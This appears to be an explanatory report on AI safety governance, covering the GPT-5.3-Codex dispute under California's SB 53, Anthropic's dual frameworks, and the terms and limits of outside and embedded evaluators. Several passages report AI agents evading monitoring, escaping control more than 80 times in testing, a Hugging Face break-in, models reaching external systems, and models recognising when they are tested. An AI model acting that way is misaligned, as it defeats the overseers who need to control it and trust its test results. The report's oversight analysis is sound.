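The European fines are much larger. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. None of these measures sets a test score at which a company must escalate.

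### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, an accusation that depended on one safeguard.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's alert thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. Its predecessor had fallen short on the test of consistency, where it scored 87% and the new model scored 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that difference is only about three successes in 102 attempts. A gap that small could easily be chance, so OpenAI was right to call the classification precautionary.

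OpenAI's framework lists several responses to High cybersecurity ability, including safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive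 way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument about the wording. The framework's entry for High cybersecurity doesn't mention autonomy, and OpenAI published its clarification with the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also cites the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with High. OpenAI's reading does have some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out sabotage.

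OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It applied protections against hacking because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, but left out misalignment safeguards because imperfect tests had not found autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending its framework before the launch, as SB 53 allows. But even with clearer wording, outsiders would have struggled to check compliance because they couldn't see how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

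California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling or fine appears to have followed. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned the same safeguard again in July, after the Hugging Face break-in.

On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. But the two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The case may therefore never settle what SB 53 required in February. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said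 the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. They could owe much more if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

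### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The newsletter thezvi describes this as submitting one document under the law while keeping a different one "for real".

If only Anthropic's compliance framework counts as its framework under SB 53, the company can break a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* without automatically breaking the law. Readers who see a strict promise in that policy should therefore check whether the compliance framework contains it too.

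But Anthropic publishes both documents, and having two isn't evidence of deception. A company that could be fined for breaking any voluntary promise would have a reason to promise less. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed how an ambitious policy could create legal trouble, and OpenAI published a separate governance framework three months later. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could still break the law by misrepresenting what it does under its voluntary policy.

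The arrangement would be easier to defend if Anthropic published a comparison of the two documents, marking every promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

### What outside checks have found

Outside evaluators have found problems that the companies missed or didn't publish. Britain's AISI caught Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and METR and Redwood Research found a way that OpenAI's agents could evade monitoring.

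These checks often come late, and the evaluators can't stop a release. AISI published its supply-chain result 25 days after Astra's launch. A company may also give evaluators too little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

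Investigators with legal powers have also complained about access. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its later complaint, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That self-reported figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

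### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. The company told Reuters that established evaluators would control their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

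The companies worried that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One proposal would have stopped evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one. This might protect secrets, but it would also prevent experienced evaluators from comparing companies directly.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A critical report from Faculty could put Accenture's business with Anthropic at risk, though Faculty may still do good work.

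METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the original promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports. If Anthropic removes confidential material, METR can say what kind of material was removed and whether METR agrees with the decision.

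OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

| Evaluator | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
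| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| METR, at OpenAI | Assess alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
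| Transluce, at OpenAI | Look for gaps in the company's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI set detailed limits on what it can publish. Its team of six will work with OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will know that evidence is missing even though they can't see it.

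Formal access is also less useful to outside evaluators if staff don't feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees over the handling of sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Evaluators should ask each company for a written rule on what its staff may tell them, and for protection for staff who follow it.

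### What Anthropic's share prospectus can confirm

Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay to investors on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei discussed it in his November essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, the filing described a delay of more than a month to improve security. The company warned that such delays could reduce its revenue and put it behind competitors.

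The filing is better evidence than a blog post because a company can be liable to investors for materially false statements in a prospectus. Its date also shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay. The two descriptions of the delay's length, "more than a month" and "at least six weeks", are consistent. Amodei gave alignment as a further reason, and outsiders can't tell whether it was a reason from the start or became one later.

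The filing can't show when Anthropic would otherwise have started training. Companies often reschedule large projects because of late data, unfinished software or a shortage of chips, and any of these could have overlapped with the security work. Investors also can't see whether the new security controls work. An evaluator with employee-level access could check the original schedule, the bookings for computing power and the list of security tasks that had to be finished before training.

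Prospectuses sometimes also contain frank statements about safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a confidential draft, called its models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The October version described four Anthropic models that had reached external computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times reported that these incidents had not been disclosed before, but Anthropic had disclosed similar break-outs that summer, so some of this may have been new detail about known events.

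Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers doesn't show how likely each one is. A prospectus can also give a different impression from the chief executive's essays. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow its progress unilaterally. The company was already delaying a training run at the time, so investors had reason to ask how long it would wait if its rivals didn't.

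### A checklist for judging an escalation

Readers can compare escalations by asking five questions. They should judge each answer separately, because a detailed system card can't make up for a safeguard that isn't working.

| Question | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company fix the threshold beforehand? | Mostly. The weapons threshold and levels of concern were already in place, but Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before launch | Mostly. The definition of Critical dated from April 2025, but OpenAI never said how many systems counted as "many" |
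| Did it publish the results? | Yes for biology, with the launch; much less for chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes by launch, but not when it first announced that it couldn't rule out Critical |
| Were the protections in place at release? | Partly. The new classifiers covered only biological weapons | Yes, according to OpenAI, but it published no passing mark for them |
| Did outsiders test the model and its safeguards? | Partly. Outsiders tested the model, but the published attacks by outside testers were on earlier versions of the classifiers | Yes. Four companies tested the safeguards, and AISI and Apollo tested the model's behaviour |
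| Did the company state the conditions for changing the protections? | Partly. Anthropic said it could lift them if further tests allowed, but gave no date or required result | Partly. OpenAI planned to widen access gradually, but gave no test or date |

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next threshold up, in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that this promise also covered early-warning tests, which the company had not published in detail when Opus 4 launched.

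Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company had discussed the change in a marked-up copy, but the main version history did not clearly mention it. A reader who used only the current policy would have missed the dropped promise. Anyone applying the checklist should compare the framework in force when the company began testing the model with the one in force at launch.
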